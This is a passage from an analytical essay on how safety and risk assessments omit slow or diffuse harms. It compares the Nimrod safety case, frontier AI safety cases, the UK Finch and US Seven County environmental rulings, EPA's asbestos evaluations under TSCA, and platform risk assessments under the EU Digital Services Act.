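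Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, a claim that has been as controversial as her argument about psychology. Peter Wilkinson, who reviewed her paper, calls it a bold statement and the main reason the paper attracted attention after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. A simple comparison of industries could not show whether safety cases work, because governments tend to require them where the work is already dangerous.

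The Nimrod case supports Leveson on one point. People who assumed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork, and Haddon-Cave himself complained that such documents are written to show that equipment is safe instead of to find what might make it unsafe. Other failures had nothing to do with the format. QinetiQ's staff could just as easily have approved a completed checklist without reading it. Prescriptive rules are also closed lists, built from past accidents, and they could not have required zonal analysis in 1969 because designers had no established method for it.

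Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" if used properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role, and doing the work in-house instead of leaving it to industry. John McDermid and Kelly, the York researchers he consulted, advised people writing safety cases to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". Most of this fits his evidence, but the case for in-house work is weaker than he suggested. In his 2017 speech he described the Nimrod safety case as "entirely outsourced", but according to his own Review, MOD staff carried out the last phase and rated H73 as tolerable.

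### What an AI safety case claims to cover

Safety researchers began adapting the method to the most capable AI models in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen (2024) sorted the arguments a developer can make into four kinds: that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

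An inability argument is the simplest of these. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl, Schuett et al., 2024) gives one for cyberattacks, in which the main claim is that a model lacks the capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. To support this claim, the developer first lists risk models, which are specific accounts of how the AI could lead to harm. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of a real attack, and defines the settings in which to test the AI on them. If the AI fails the tasks under fair conditions, the developer infers that it could not do much to bring about the harm.

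Suppose a developer lists two risk models, a novice who wants to shut down a hospital's computers and an expert who wants to find new flaws in banking software. The AI can't do the test tasks for either. The developer can now claim that, as far as the tests can tell, the AI doesn't enable serious damage in either of these two ways. The claim does not cover a swindler who uses the AI to write a million convincing emails and steals €20 from each person who falls for one. Nor does it cover harms outside cyber risk, such as bad medical advice or nurses losing their skill at ranking patients. The template is open about its subject, so these omissions are not a fault in the reasoning, but readers would be wrong to shorten "no unacceptable cyber risk" to "safe".

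Inability arguments work when a harm requires a rare and difficult ability that a tester can show the model lacks. They are particularly hard to extend to slow and diffuse harms, which can come from ordinary abilities used very often. Every commercial chatbot can write a plausible email or hold a friendly conversation, for example. For such harms, a developer would have to study what happens to users over time or argue that its safeguards work. Even for cyberattacks, an inability argument fails once a new model acquires the ability.

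H73 also shows that a safety case can list a risk and still underrate it. In an AI safety case, a weak test can make a risk look smaller than it is, as the word "improbable" did in the Nimrod log. If the testers give a model poor tools or too little time, it may fail an exercise that a determined attacker could get it to complete, and the developer will then record the risk as low. Counting the entries would not reveal this. A reader needs to know what evidence supports each rating and how many questions were still open when the developer decided to release the model.

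Like any safety case, an inability case also needs a separate argument that its list is complete. *MASSC Issue 3*, the MOD's current manual on aircraft safety cases, advises authors to limit the top claim to a defined aircraft, operation and environment, because claiming safety in all circumstances would be unrealistic. In one of its worked examples, the claim that flying orders deal with the hazards assumes "that all credible Hazards have been identified", and the author must justify that assumption elsewhere in the safety case.

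For that justification, the manual suggests methods such as systematically analysing what each function of the aircraft could do wrong, studying past accidents and incidents, and comparing the aircraft with a similar one. Assessors must also be able to explain how they carried out the search and who took part. These steps can show that the search was careful, but not that it found everything. An AI developer can follow the same procedure but has less information to work from. A new model may have abilities that no earlier one had, and the public can use a general-purpose system in ways that nobody defined beforehand, whereas an air force decides where its aircraft fly.

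Habli, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2025) try to widen the search for harms in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They begin with the whole system in the setting where people use it, and treat the AI model as one part. They consider safety alongside other ethical concerns, including privacy and equity, and pay special attention to hazardous behaviour that emerges from the new capabilities of frontier models. In the hospital example, an assessor who followed this approach would have to examine the ward as well as the ranking software, and would be more likely to notice the nurses' declining skill.

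The wider scope brings in harms that are harder to measure than success at a hacking exercise, so more entries are likely to rest on judgment or remain open. A developer that publishes a narrow case with every entry closed may look safer than one that publishes a broad case with a third of its entries unresolved, even if the second developer has looked harder. Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases" would help a little, since readers would expect a risk case to contain unresolved risks.

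## Environmental reviews and the emissions caused beyond the project

Unlike the Nimrod's assessors, who listed the fatal hazard but rated it wrongly, the company behind an oil site in Surrey, in southern England, left its project's largest effect on the climate out of its environmental review and openly explained why. The UK Supreme Court decided the dispute in 2024. A year later, the US Supreme Court ruled on a similar omission from the review of a railway for carrying oil and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

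The harm from greenhouse gases is extremely diffuse. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever people release it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to emissions from a particular well.

### The oil site at Horse Hill

Horse Hill Developments applied to Surrey County Council for permission to drill four new wells beside two existing ones and extract about 3.3 million tonnes of oil over 20 years. UK regulations implementing an EU directive require an environmental assessment for commercial oil extraction on this scale. The assessment must cover significant direct and indirect effects on the climate. The developer writes the main report, but can first ask the council what to include. The council advised Horse Hill Developments to consider the global warming that the oil and gas would cause.

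The developer did not follow this advice. It counted only the greenhouse gases released inside the site boundary, which came to 140,958 tonnes of carbon dioxide over the project's life. It compared this total with the UK's carbon budget, the legal cap on national emissions over five years, and described the effect on the climate as "negligible".

In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court compared the project's on-site emissions with the emissions from burning its oil, which the developer had left out. A council officer had calculated the omitted emissions for the court case by multiplying the expected tonnes of oil by 3.22, the estimated tonnes of carbon dioxide from burning each tonne. The result was 10.6 million tonnes, about 75 times the on-site figure. This kind of imbalance is typical of oil projects. Verfassungsblog's *Downstream Emissions as Climate Impacts*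 puts emissions after production at 67 to 95% of oil's total.

The developer argued that burning the oil was not part of the project and was outside the operator's control. It also argued that planning officials could assume other regulators would deal with pollution from later stages. The council accepted these reasons and gave permission in September 2019. Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the decision and lost in two lower courts before winning in the Supreme Court by three votes to two.

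Lord Leggatt, who wrote the majority judgment, treated the matter as a question of cause and effect. Lawyers often ask whether something would have happened "but for" an earlier event, a weak test that many remote causes pass. Extraction at Horse Hill passed a much stronger test because it was both necessary and sufficient for the emissions. It was necessary because nobody could burn the oil if it stayed in the ground. It was also sufficient because, as both sides agreed, customers would inevitably burn the oil once refineries had processed it. In Lord Leggatt's view, the distance and number of steps between extraction and burning did not change that.

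The majority rejected the argument about control by the same reasoning, because the operator could prevent all of these emissions by leaving the oil in the ground. It also held that an authority must describe an effect even if it expects another regulator to deal with it, so that the public can see and comment on that assumption. In this case, no one had identified a regulator that could prevent the emissions. A similar requirement would help in the hospital example, where the developer and the hospital each leave a task to the other.

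The Court of Appeal had let each council judge for itself whether the causal connection was "sufficient". The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this, because two councils could then give opposite answers about the same kind of well and both be right.

*Finch* requires assessors to include an effect only if it is likely and they have enough evidence to assess it. An assessment of a steelworks could reasonably leave out the emissions from cars made with its steel, because those depend on many later decisions about what people make with the steel and how they use it. Lord Leggatt distinguished an Irish case about a cheese factory on similar grounds. The factory's demand for milk might have led farmers to keep more cows, but nobody could say how many. Many diffuse harms are more like these examples than like the oil emissions in *Finch*, so the ruling would do little to make assessors count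 them.

On the grades of evidence set out earlier, this counts as an assessment that a court found deficient. The developer certainly knew about the emissions, because the council had asked it to include them, and a low figure presumably suited it. But it published its reasons for leaving them out, and a High Court judge and two Supreme Court justices agreed that the law did not require it to count them. The judgment contains no evidence that the developer read the law in bad faith.

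An Oslo court had already reached the same conclusion about three Norwegian oil and gas projects in January 2024. In *A duty to assess an oil project's downstream greenhouse gas emissions*, Mayer (2025) sees *Finch* as contributing to an emerging global consensus on fossil-fuel projects. In *Downstream Scope 3 Emissions*, the lawyers Spannuth and Nagy (2025) describe the supplementary guidance on these emissions that the British government has issued since *Finch*.

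### The railway in the Uinta Basin

The American case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah that would connect the oil wells of the Uinta Basin to the national network, so that trains could carry their waxy crude to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that authorises new railways, had to assess the project under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). It approved the line without studying in detail the effects of extra drilling in the basin and extra refining on the coast.

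Eagle County, in neighbouring Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled largely in their favour. It held that the Board had to study the effects of more oil production, because this was the railway's "undisputed purpose" and the Board could refuse permission if the environmental damage outweighed the benefits.

The US Supreme Court reversed this decision 8–0 in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, the majority held that an agency must study the effects of the project under review but need not study those of projects separate in time or place, even if they are foreseeable and could not happen without it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, noted that the Board had no authority over oil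 wells or refineries, and that other parties would have to start any new ones.

The majority also told judges to defer to agencies on how broad and how detailed a review should be, as long as the agencies' choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that, under the rule on separate projects, courts decide for themselves whether an agency has authority over another project, since that is a question of law. They defer to the agency on whether the other project is separate in time and place, since that is a question of fact. Agencies therefore have wide freedom to decide which effects a review covers.

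An agency may still have to consider the project's own effects far away, as when polluted run-off harms fish many miles downstream. It may also study more than the law requires. Kavanaugh expected other agencies to review the separate projects, but Kranz and Perls point out that the Court offered no evidence for this, and that Congress or the agencies may exempt more projects from review. The extra drilling could then go unreviewed.

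The objections that the Congressional Research Service describes concerned wildlife, vegetation and pollution near refineries rather than the climate, but the rule also applies to greenhouse gases. An American agency could probably use it to leave out the burning of Horse Hill's oil, because refiners and motorists are third parties the agency does not regulate. How a court would treat the railway under *Finch* is harder to predict. Customers would burn the oil it carried just as inevitably as Horse Hill's, but the amount of extra oil depended on decisions that drilling companies had yet to make.

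### Direct, indirect and cumulative effects

NEPA is a short law, and for most of its history agencies relied on regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, to decide what to study. In 1978 CEQ divided effects into three types. Direct effects happen at the same time and place as the project, such as construction noise from a new motorway. Indirect effects come later or further away but are still reasonably foreseeable, such as the housing estates that follow the motorway. Cumulative effects are the project's effects combined with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, such as the total loss of farmland to that motorway and later ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* notes that opponents have often sued agencies for missing one of these types.

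Cumulative effects matter most for diffuse harm, because assessing them means adding up contributions that look small on their own. They have also had the least secure place in the rules. CEQ dropped the requirement to consider them in 2020, under President Trump, and restored it in 2022, under President Biden.

In June 2023, Congress amended the statute itself to require agencies to consider the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the proposed agency action". The EU chose the same general test for high-risk AI systems, but since *Seven County* an American agency can leave out an effect it foresees if that effect comes from a separate project. The amended law does not mention cumulative effects, as CEQ pointed out to agencies in February 2025.

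That month CEQ also withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective April 2025. It argued that it had lost the power to issue them when President Trump revoked a 1977 executive order. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program has tracked the changes since then. CEQ withdrew its guidance on greenhouse gases the day before the *Seven County* ruling. In September 2025 it advised agencies to concentrate on direct effects. It told them they need not consider effects they cannot prevent because the activities causing them are outside their authority or would be started by a third party. It finalized the withdrawal of the regulations in January 2026 and withdrew 18 older guidance documents that June. Each agency now follows its own rules or guidance, so two agencies may list different effects for similar projects.

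Another change, from April 2026, lets an agency justify exempting a category of projects from detailed review by citing earlier assessments that predicted no significant harm. Under the previous guidance, the agency also had to monitor finished projects to check that those predictions had come true. Without that check, an effect that the earlier assessors missed is more likely to be left off later lists of harms too.

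### When every project is too small to matter

The Horse Hill developer called its emissions negligible because they were a small share of a very large total. Almost any project can use this argument, even one whose assessment counts all the emissions it causes. A single oil field adds so little to world emissions that nobody could measure its effect on temperature, so stopping it would seem to achieve nothing.

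The numbers in this example are invented, except that each project is about the size of Horse Hill. Suppose the world can release another 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before it passes an agreed temperature limit, and existing sources will release 190 billion of that. Assessors may leave out any project that would use less than 0.1% of the allowance. Developers around the world then propose 3,000 oil projects.

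| | Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | Share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for one project | 200 | 0.1% |
| One project | 10 | 0.005% |
| All 3,000 projects | 30,000 | 15% |
| Existing sources | 190,000 | 95% |
| Existing sources and all projects | 220,000 | 110% |

Each project uses a twentieth of what the threshold permits, but together they push the world 10% over its limit. The assessors' arithmetic is correct, but the rule is flawed because it compares each project with the threshold and ignores how many projects there are. After the first 1,000 projects use up all the room left under the world's limit, the next one still looks as harmless as each of them did.

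A lower threshold would cover these projects, but developers could respond by dividing large projects into small ones. US law forbids agencies from splitting a project to make its effects look smaller, a practice known as segmentation. Kranz and Perls worry that *Seven County* has blurred the difference between one project split in two and two separate projects.

A better version of the argument is that other producers would replace any oil left undeveloped. Hasselman and Erickson, in an article published by the environmental law group Earthjustice, object that American agencies commonly assume new fuel will mostly displace other fuel, which makes a project's net emissions look small. Studies cited by the UK Supreme Court suggest that replacement is only partial, with each barrel left undeveloped eventually reducing world consumption by between 0.2 and 0.6 barrels.

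On those estimates, burning Horse Hill's oil would add roughly 2 to 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 10.6 million, which is still at least 15 times the on-site figure. The 3,000 projects in the example would add 6,000 to 18,000 million tonnes. The world's limit falls within that range, so the amount of replacement can determine whether the projects exceed it. An assessor can find this out only by adding the projects up, a step missing from the small-share argument.

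Some of the 3,000 projects fit within the limit, so the limit doesn't imply that a council should refuse any particular well. Nobody can tell which projects should go ahead by studying them one at a time.

### The case for narrow reviews

Lord Sales, who dissented in *Finch*, thought that national governments should make that choice because, unlike a county council, they can set carbon budgets, negotiate with other countries and balance one industry against another. If a developer gave the council a figure for the emissions from burning its oil, the council could do little with it except refuse permission because the figure was large, and that would replace national policy with its own. He considered it disproportionate to make developers collect information that local officials could not properly use.

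Three US justices, led by Sonia Sotomayor, took a similar view in *Seven County*. Railways have to carry any lawful freight, so the Board could not have rejected the line because of harm caused by the oil on its trains. The justices saw no reason to require a study of harm that the Board could not lawfully act on. Their argument is stronger than the majority's because it depends on whether the agency could use the information, not on how far away the harm occurs.

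Lord Leggatt answered that an assessment also informs the public, so people can debate a project using facts even if national policy makes approval almost certain. Relying on national carbon budgets also has a practical weakness. The UK's budget excludes emissions from British oil burned abroad, and nobody could say where customers would burn Horse Hill's oil. The country where they burned it might count the emissions, but that would limit total emissions only if its own budget were strict enough. In 2023 the United Nations Environment Programme found that governments planned to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel in 2030 as would be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

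Delay is a more practical objection. Federal agencies take over 100,000 actions a year that are subject to NEPA, and the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) ranks NEPA among the most frequently litigated federal environmental laws. Wedeking (2025) complains that before *Seven County* an opponent could always object that an agency's data were too old or that it had missed another alternative. An agency that loses in court may have to redo its work, so it has good reason to write longer reviews than necessary. Dobkin (2025) likewise concludes that lawsuits have made reviews broader, slower and more expensive.

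Kavanaugh thought the result was that fewer projects get finished and the rest cost more, SCOTUSblog reported. Kranz and Perls, who are wary of the ruling, accept that the requirements have also frustrated people trying to build projects that would help the environment. This is perhaps the best argument for keeping reviews narrow, even for someone who cares only about the climate, because a review that delays a clean power plant by several years prolongs the use of whatever the plant would have replaced.

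Critics choose striking examples. Wedeking notes that the assessment of the Utah railway ran to 3,600 pages, or about 41 for each mile of track. An article in Bloomberg Law describes an Alaskan gold mine that began production 17 years late because of NEPA reviews and litigation. Two of its authors had represented a mining association in *Seven County*. A single mine can illustrate how bad a delay can get but can't establish how long reviews usually take. The railway assessment did not include a detailed study of drilling and refining, so such a study can't explain its length.

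In 2025 the Department of the Interior introduced an optional procedure that allows 28 days, instead of the usual two years, for a full assessment of some energy projects. Kranz and Perls warn that if agencies cut reviews sharply, especially public comment, they may face more lawsuits and approve projects more slowly.

A review can cover a wide range of effects without being long. One council officer estimated Horse Hill's largest emissions with a single multiplication. Predicting where companies would drill in the Uinta Basin, and what would happen to the wildlife there, could take years, and the predictions could still be wrong. Under the rule in *Finch*, an effect counts only if there is enough evidence to assess it. An agency following that rule would have to do the multiplication but could skip much of the guesswork about drilling. It could also leave out a serious harm that nobody has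 yet learned to estimate.

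## Asbestos and the uses a US regulator left out

In 2017, after scientists had spent decades estimating the harm from asbestos, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided not to count the asbestos already in buildings. Unlike an environmental review of a single project, such as an oil site or a railway, an EPA chemical evaluation covers a substance wherever people use it. Its results therefore depend heavily on which uses the agency counts.

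Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that builders once used widely for insulation and fireproofing. People who breathe in the fibres can develop lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs) or asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), usually decades later. EPA issued a ban in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in 1991 (Gelman, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, 2026). Congress named court decisions among its reasons for amending the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 2016.

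### What counts as a condition of use

The amended law requires EPA to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "under the conditions of use", without considering costs. If the chemical does, EPA must regulate it. The conditions of use are the circumstances, "as determined by the Administrator", in which a chemical is intended, known or reasonably foreseen to be manufactured, processed, distributed, used or disposed of. That list is open-ended, and EPA has three years to work through it for each high-priority chemical, with a possible six-month extension.

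EPA issued its procedures for these evaluations in July 2017. The rule itself repeated the law's definition, but the preamble, the explanation published with it, excluded three kinds of activity:

- *Legacy uses*, where a product remains in use although nobody makes or sells the chemical for that purpose any more, as with old asbestos insulation.
- *Associated disposals*, such as the future removal of that insulation during a renovation.
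- *Legacy disposals*, such as insulation that already lies in a landfill.

Environmental groups, health groups and a union challenged the rule. The Ninth Circuit's *Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families v. USEPA* (2019) sets out EPA's reasons. The agency argued that wording such as "to be manufactured" is forward-looking and covers chemicals that companies still make or sell. It also doubted that it could regulate old uses. It could stop a company from making a flame retardant for furniture, for example, but not stop a family from using a sofa that already contained it. Finally, EPA said that it had little time and should deal quickly with the worst risks, which it believed did not come from legacy activities, although it was proposing not to evaluate the risk from those activities.

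The court agreed that the definition concerns future activity, but pointed out that people will keep using old insulation and eventually dispose of it. The law joins manufacture, use and disposal with "or", so a future use counts even if manufacture has stopped. EPA's power to determine the conditions of use did not allow it to ignore that definition. The court therefore struck down the exclusion of legacy uses and associated disposals. It did not rule on whether EPA could regulate old uses, though the challengers noted that the agency had already issued rules under TSCA to protect people from old asbestos.

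The court sided with EPA on legacy disposals, because asbestos that has already been buried will not be disposed of again. It suggested, however, that a later leak may count as a new disposal.

The challengers also feared that EPA would declare uses safe one at a time. They accepted that one dangerous use is enough to show that a chemical is dangerous, but argued that EPA had to consider all of a chemical's uses together before calling it safe. The court dismissed this challenge as speculative because the rule was too ambiguous to show what EPA would do.

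### The two parts of the asbestos evaluation

After the ruling, EPA split its work on asbestos into two parts. The first, finished in December 2020, covered only current uses of chrysotile, the one type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The agency's Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, a panel of outside experts, had objected that the draft understated the risk by leaving out older material and other fibre types. EPA covered those in the second part, which it completed in late 2024 under a legal settlement with campaigners.

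| | Part 1 (2020) | Part 2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres | Chrysotile | Chrysotile and other types, including those that contaminate some talc |
| Uses | Six categories still current, such as vehicle brakes, gaskets and equipment for making chlorine | Material already installed, such as insulation and floor tiles, and its disposal |
| Conclusion | Unreasonable risk in all six categories | Unreasonable risk, mainly when people disturb the material |
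| Regulation | Ban issued in March 2024 | EPA says it will propose a rule by June 2027 |

The second part found risks to construction and demolition workers, firefighters and people renovating their own homes. Intact asbestos material releases few fibres if left undisturbed. Neither part ranks old uses against new ones, but the second part's findings make it hard to defend EPA's earlier suggestion that legacy uses were a lesser concern.

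Dividing the evaluation let EPA ban current uses before finishing its study of old buildings, since one dangerous use is enough to justify regulation. But it left people exposed to the older material waiting for a rule. According to Duvall, Carra and colleagues (2026), in *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, EPA missed a December 2025 deadline to propose a rule for legacy asbestos, and the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization sued in April 2026. In June EPA said it needed more information and moved the date to June 2027, ten years after it first tried to leave legacy uses out.

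The ban on current uses survived in November 2026, when the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to it. Chemical industry associations thought the ban went too far, while health groups and firefighters' unions argued that EPA should also have banned other fibre types and uses. Judge Kurt Engelhardt, writing for the court in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), held that none of them had shown standing, the personal injury that entitles someone to sue, so the court did not consider whether EPA had left out too much.

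The court's reasoning matters for harms that take years to appear. The firefighters cited figures showing that they develop mesothelioma at twice the general population's rate, but Gelman reports that the court called their claim of increased risk vague conjecture. The United Steelworkers union lost partly because it described thousands of exposed workers without naming one. The union had helped win the 2019 case, in which EPA conceded that the challengers had standing and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Poor legal briefs contributed a good deal to the later defeat, so better-prepared groups may do better. But a worker who breathes in fibres today may not fall ill for 30 years, and until then can show only an increased risk.

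### Exposure that another law covers

In 2018, when EPA refined its plans for the first ten chemical evaluations, it also excluded many exposures through air, water and waste. It reasoned that other laws it administers, such as the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, already dealt with them. The offices responsible for those laws had their own experts and powers. By not repeating their work, EPA hoped to meet its deadlines and concentrate on exposures that nobody else was handling.

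The concern about time was genuine. More than two dozen existing chemicals have entered the evaluation process, and Borst (2026) reports in *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* that EPA finished none of the evaluations by its legal deadline.

A law can cover a type of pollution without limiting a particular chemical. Regulators may also consider costs when they set limits for drinking water, whereas a TSCA evaluation has to ignore them. And when each office studies only one route of exposure, nobody adds up the total. Suppose a hypothetical solvent is safe up to a total of 10 micrograms a day, and a factory worker who lives near the plant takes it in by three routes. Each route could supply less than 10 micrograms while the total exceeds that limit.

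| Route | Micrograms a day | Share of the safe limit |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the solvent at work | 5 | 50% |
| Drinking tap water | 4 | 40% |
| Breathing air near the plant | 3 | 30% |
| All three | 12 | 120% |

In an evaluation that leaves air and water to other offices, this worker's exposure is half the limit. The water office finds 40% of the limit and the air office 30%, so all three offices conclude that the worker is safe, although the total is 20% over the limit. Eliminating any one of the exposures would bring the total below the limit, but an office that looks only at its own route has no reason to act.

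The sum assumes that the solvent does the same damage whichever way it enters the body. For substances that cause cancer, such as asbestos, assessors usually assume that no dose is safe, and instead add up the extra chance of cancer from each exposure. A homeowner who replaces old brakes and later tears out old insulation faces both risks, but the first part of the asbestos evaluation included only the risk from the brakes.

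Adding exposures can also overstate the total if an assessor uses the highest plausible figure for every route, since there may be no one who is exposed that much by all of them. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, submitted in a case about the solvent methylene chloride, business groups argue more broadly that judging a "whole chemical" at once overstates its risk and ignores practices that reduce it. The remedy for unrealistic totals, though, is better data on how exposures overlap, because treating each route separately assumes that they never do.

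In 2019, EPA's scientific advisers reviewed the draft evaluation of 1,4-dioxane, a solvent that also forms as a by-product when companies make other chemicals. They warned that if every EPA office left a risk out because another office was assessing it, the public would never get an overall assessment. They wanted EPA to include the other offices' results where these existed and to assess the risks itself where they did not. This would avoid most of the duplication that worried the agency.

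EPA had also planned to leave 1,4-dioxane produced as a by-product out of that evaluation and cover it when it evaluated the other chemicals. The exposure would have gone uncounted until EPA reached each of those chemicals, which could take decades at its recent pace. In November 2024 the agency covered by-products and drinking water in a supplement and found an unreasonable risk from some contaminated water. Companies have challenged the finding, and EPA told the court in May 2025 that it was reconsidering the science. Even so, the case shows that adding an exposure route can change the conclusion.

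### The 2024 rule and the proposal to replace it

EPA rewrote its procedures in 2024. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, explained that the new rule forbids EPA to exclude any condition of use or exposure route. The rule also requires a single decision on whether each chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and EPA may no longer assume that workers wear protective equipment. EPA can still decide how closely to study each use. According to JD Supra's *EPA Amends Procedural Framework Rule*, it may assess a use qualitatively if the available information suggests that it contributes very little to the risk. A minor use may therefore need only a paragraph, which answers part of the objection about deadlines and still gives outsiders a judgment they can dispute.

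In September 2025, under President Trump, EPA proposed to reverse much of this. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* describes a rule that would let the agency exclude particular uses, and exposures unlikely to result in unreasonable risk. EPA would have to judge how dangerous an exposure is before deciding whether to evaluate it. Each of the three routes in the solvent example might be excluded if judged on its own, so the outcome would depend on whether EPA added them up first.

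EPA planned to finish the new rule in April 2026 but had not done so by 29 June, when Duvall and colleagues reviewed its progress. The 2024 rule was therefore still in force, and a court case against it was on hold.

Daily practice may change sooner than the rule. In a training video that a watchdog group released in June 2026, a senior EPA science adviser told staff studying a chemical, "when it passes, stop." Stopping early is a sensible way to save effort if the first calculation uses pessimistic assumptions and includes every route of exposure. But if it includes only the workplace, the solvent passes at 50% and staff stop before checking the tap water.

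Courts have faulted EPA both for leaving exposures out and for finding risks on weak evidence. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for not regulating the chemical in wastewater, solid waste and some other routes. The ruling rests on a part of TSCA that applies only to certain long-lasting chemicals. In September the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's methylene chloride rule and the risk finding behind it. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, takes this ruling as a warning that EPA must support its actions with strong evidence. Officials who expect a lawsuit over every weak entry may prefer a shorter list, and slow or diffuse harms are often the hardest to document.

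### Grading the omissions

The decision to leave out old asbestos belongs in the third of the four grades of evidence, because a court found it unlawful. EPA knew about the harm, since its own preamble gave old insulation as an example. The evidence about motive is weaker. Courthouse News, citing court records, reports that EPA dropped a more comprehensive approach in spring 2017, after the Trump administration appointed a "former chemical-industry advocate" to the agency. In EWG's *Court*, a campaign group that took part in the lawsuit says the exclusions followed lobbying by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group.

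This suggests that industry wanted a narrower rule and had influence, but not that officials thought their reading of the law was wrong. EPA had its own interest in a shorter list because it was struggling to meet deadlines. But it gave lack of time as one of its reasons and published the exclusion where opponents could challenge it. Calling the omission strategic would require more evidence, such as internal messages showing that officials adopted the legal argument as a pretext.

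The exclusion of air, water and waste fits the second grade, an omission explained by a stated criterion. The 2019 ruling did not decide whether this exclusion was lawful. The scientific advisers criticised it strongly, but their job was to review the science, not to interpret TSCA. The exclusion of asbestos already in landfills is in the same grade, but a court has upheld its criterion.

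## Social media platforms' assessments under the EU Digital Services Act

US law left EPA to work out which uses of asbestos to count, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) names several of the harms that the largest online platforms must examine. These include harm to children and to mental well-being, which often builds up over months of use. The platforms' published assessments can therefore be used to test whether a slow harm gets proper attention once a law has named it.

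### The mixed list in Article 34

Article 34 of the DSA applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each provider must identify the systemic risks that come from its service's design, its algorithms or the way people use it. It must do this every year and before launching any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

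The assessment must include four groups of risk, which Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) sets out:

- the spread of illegal content;
- actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, including the rights of the child;
- actual or foreseeable harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- actual or foreseeable harm to minors or to public health, harm relating to gender-based violence, and "serious negative consequences" for people's physical and mental well-being.

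Companies must also look for systemic risks that the list doesn't name, which makes it a mixed list. Its general test is wider than the AI Act's because it covers foreseeable harms, not just "reasonably" foreseeable ones, and because Article 34 has no clause that excuses a company from listing risks it cannot reasonably reduce.

The article itself does not mention addictive design. Verfassungsblog places it in the second and fourth groups, citing two of the law's explanatory recitals. The word "serious" in the fourth group sets a severity threshold. A company that applied this threshold to each person separately could leave out a small loss of sleep, even if it affected millions of teenagers.

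Once a company has identified its risks, Article 35 requires it to reduce them with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. An outside auditor checks the work, and the company publishes its own report and the auditor's.

### What the companies listed

The companies finished their first assessments in the summer of 2023, but the public did not see them until November 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reviews the reports on the first 19 services and lists their coverage of problematic overuse and other harms to minors as a strength. In a separate commentary, the institute identified two basic gaps: the companies had not meaningfully assessed how the design of their services contributes to risk, and had disclosed too little about their data, metrics and methods.

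The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) looks more closely at six services: Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. This coalition of campaign groups concluded that the companies wrote mostly about harmful content and the people who post it, and neglected risks from the design of their services. This matters for slow harm, because a feed can keep a teenager awake every night without containing a dangerous video that a moderator could delete.

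The table gives the coalition's reading of how five of the services dealt with heavy use.

| Service | What the company wrote about heavy use | Measures it cited |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The service may stimulate behavioural addictions in children | Break and bedtime reminders, autoplay off for supervised accounts and YouTube Kids |
| Facebook | One mention of "problematic use" in 95 pages, as background to a measure | Time-management tools |
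| Instagram | No specific risk named | Time-management tools |
| TikTok | No direct acknowledgement that its design contributes | Screen-time tools |
| X | Heavy use may increase the risk of depression, anxiety and self-harm | A ban on posts that promote suicide or self-harm |

Only Google, which owns YouTube, treated addiction in children as something the service itself might cause, but it did not explain how it had checked whether its reminders worked. X listed a harm that develops slowly but addressed it with a rule about which posts are allowed, which does not help someone who spends five hours a day reading permitted posts.

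Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave overuse no section of its own because it treats physical and mental harm as a factor that contributes to every risk area. That is defensible, since too much time online can affect sleep, privacy and relationships all at once. But it also means that nobody at Meta has to rate overuse, so readers have no rating to dispute.

Other omissions came from how companies described their users. TikTok wrote that its service was not specifically aimed at minors or mostly used by them, and X told its auditor that minors were a very small proportion of its account holders. But even 1% of users is 450,000 people on a platform that only just meets the DSA's threshold. TikTok also used a standard classification of children's online risks as content, contact, conduct and contract, but according to the coalition it left out contract risks, which include commercial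 exploitation.

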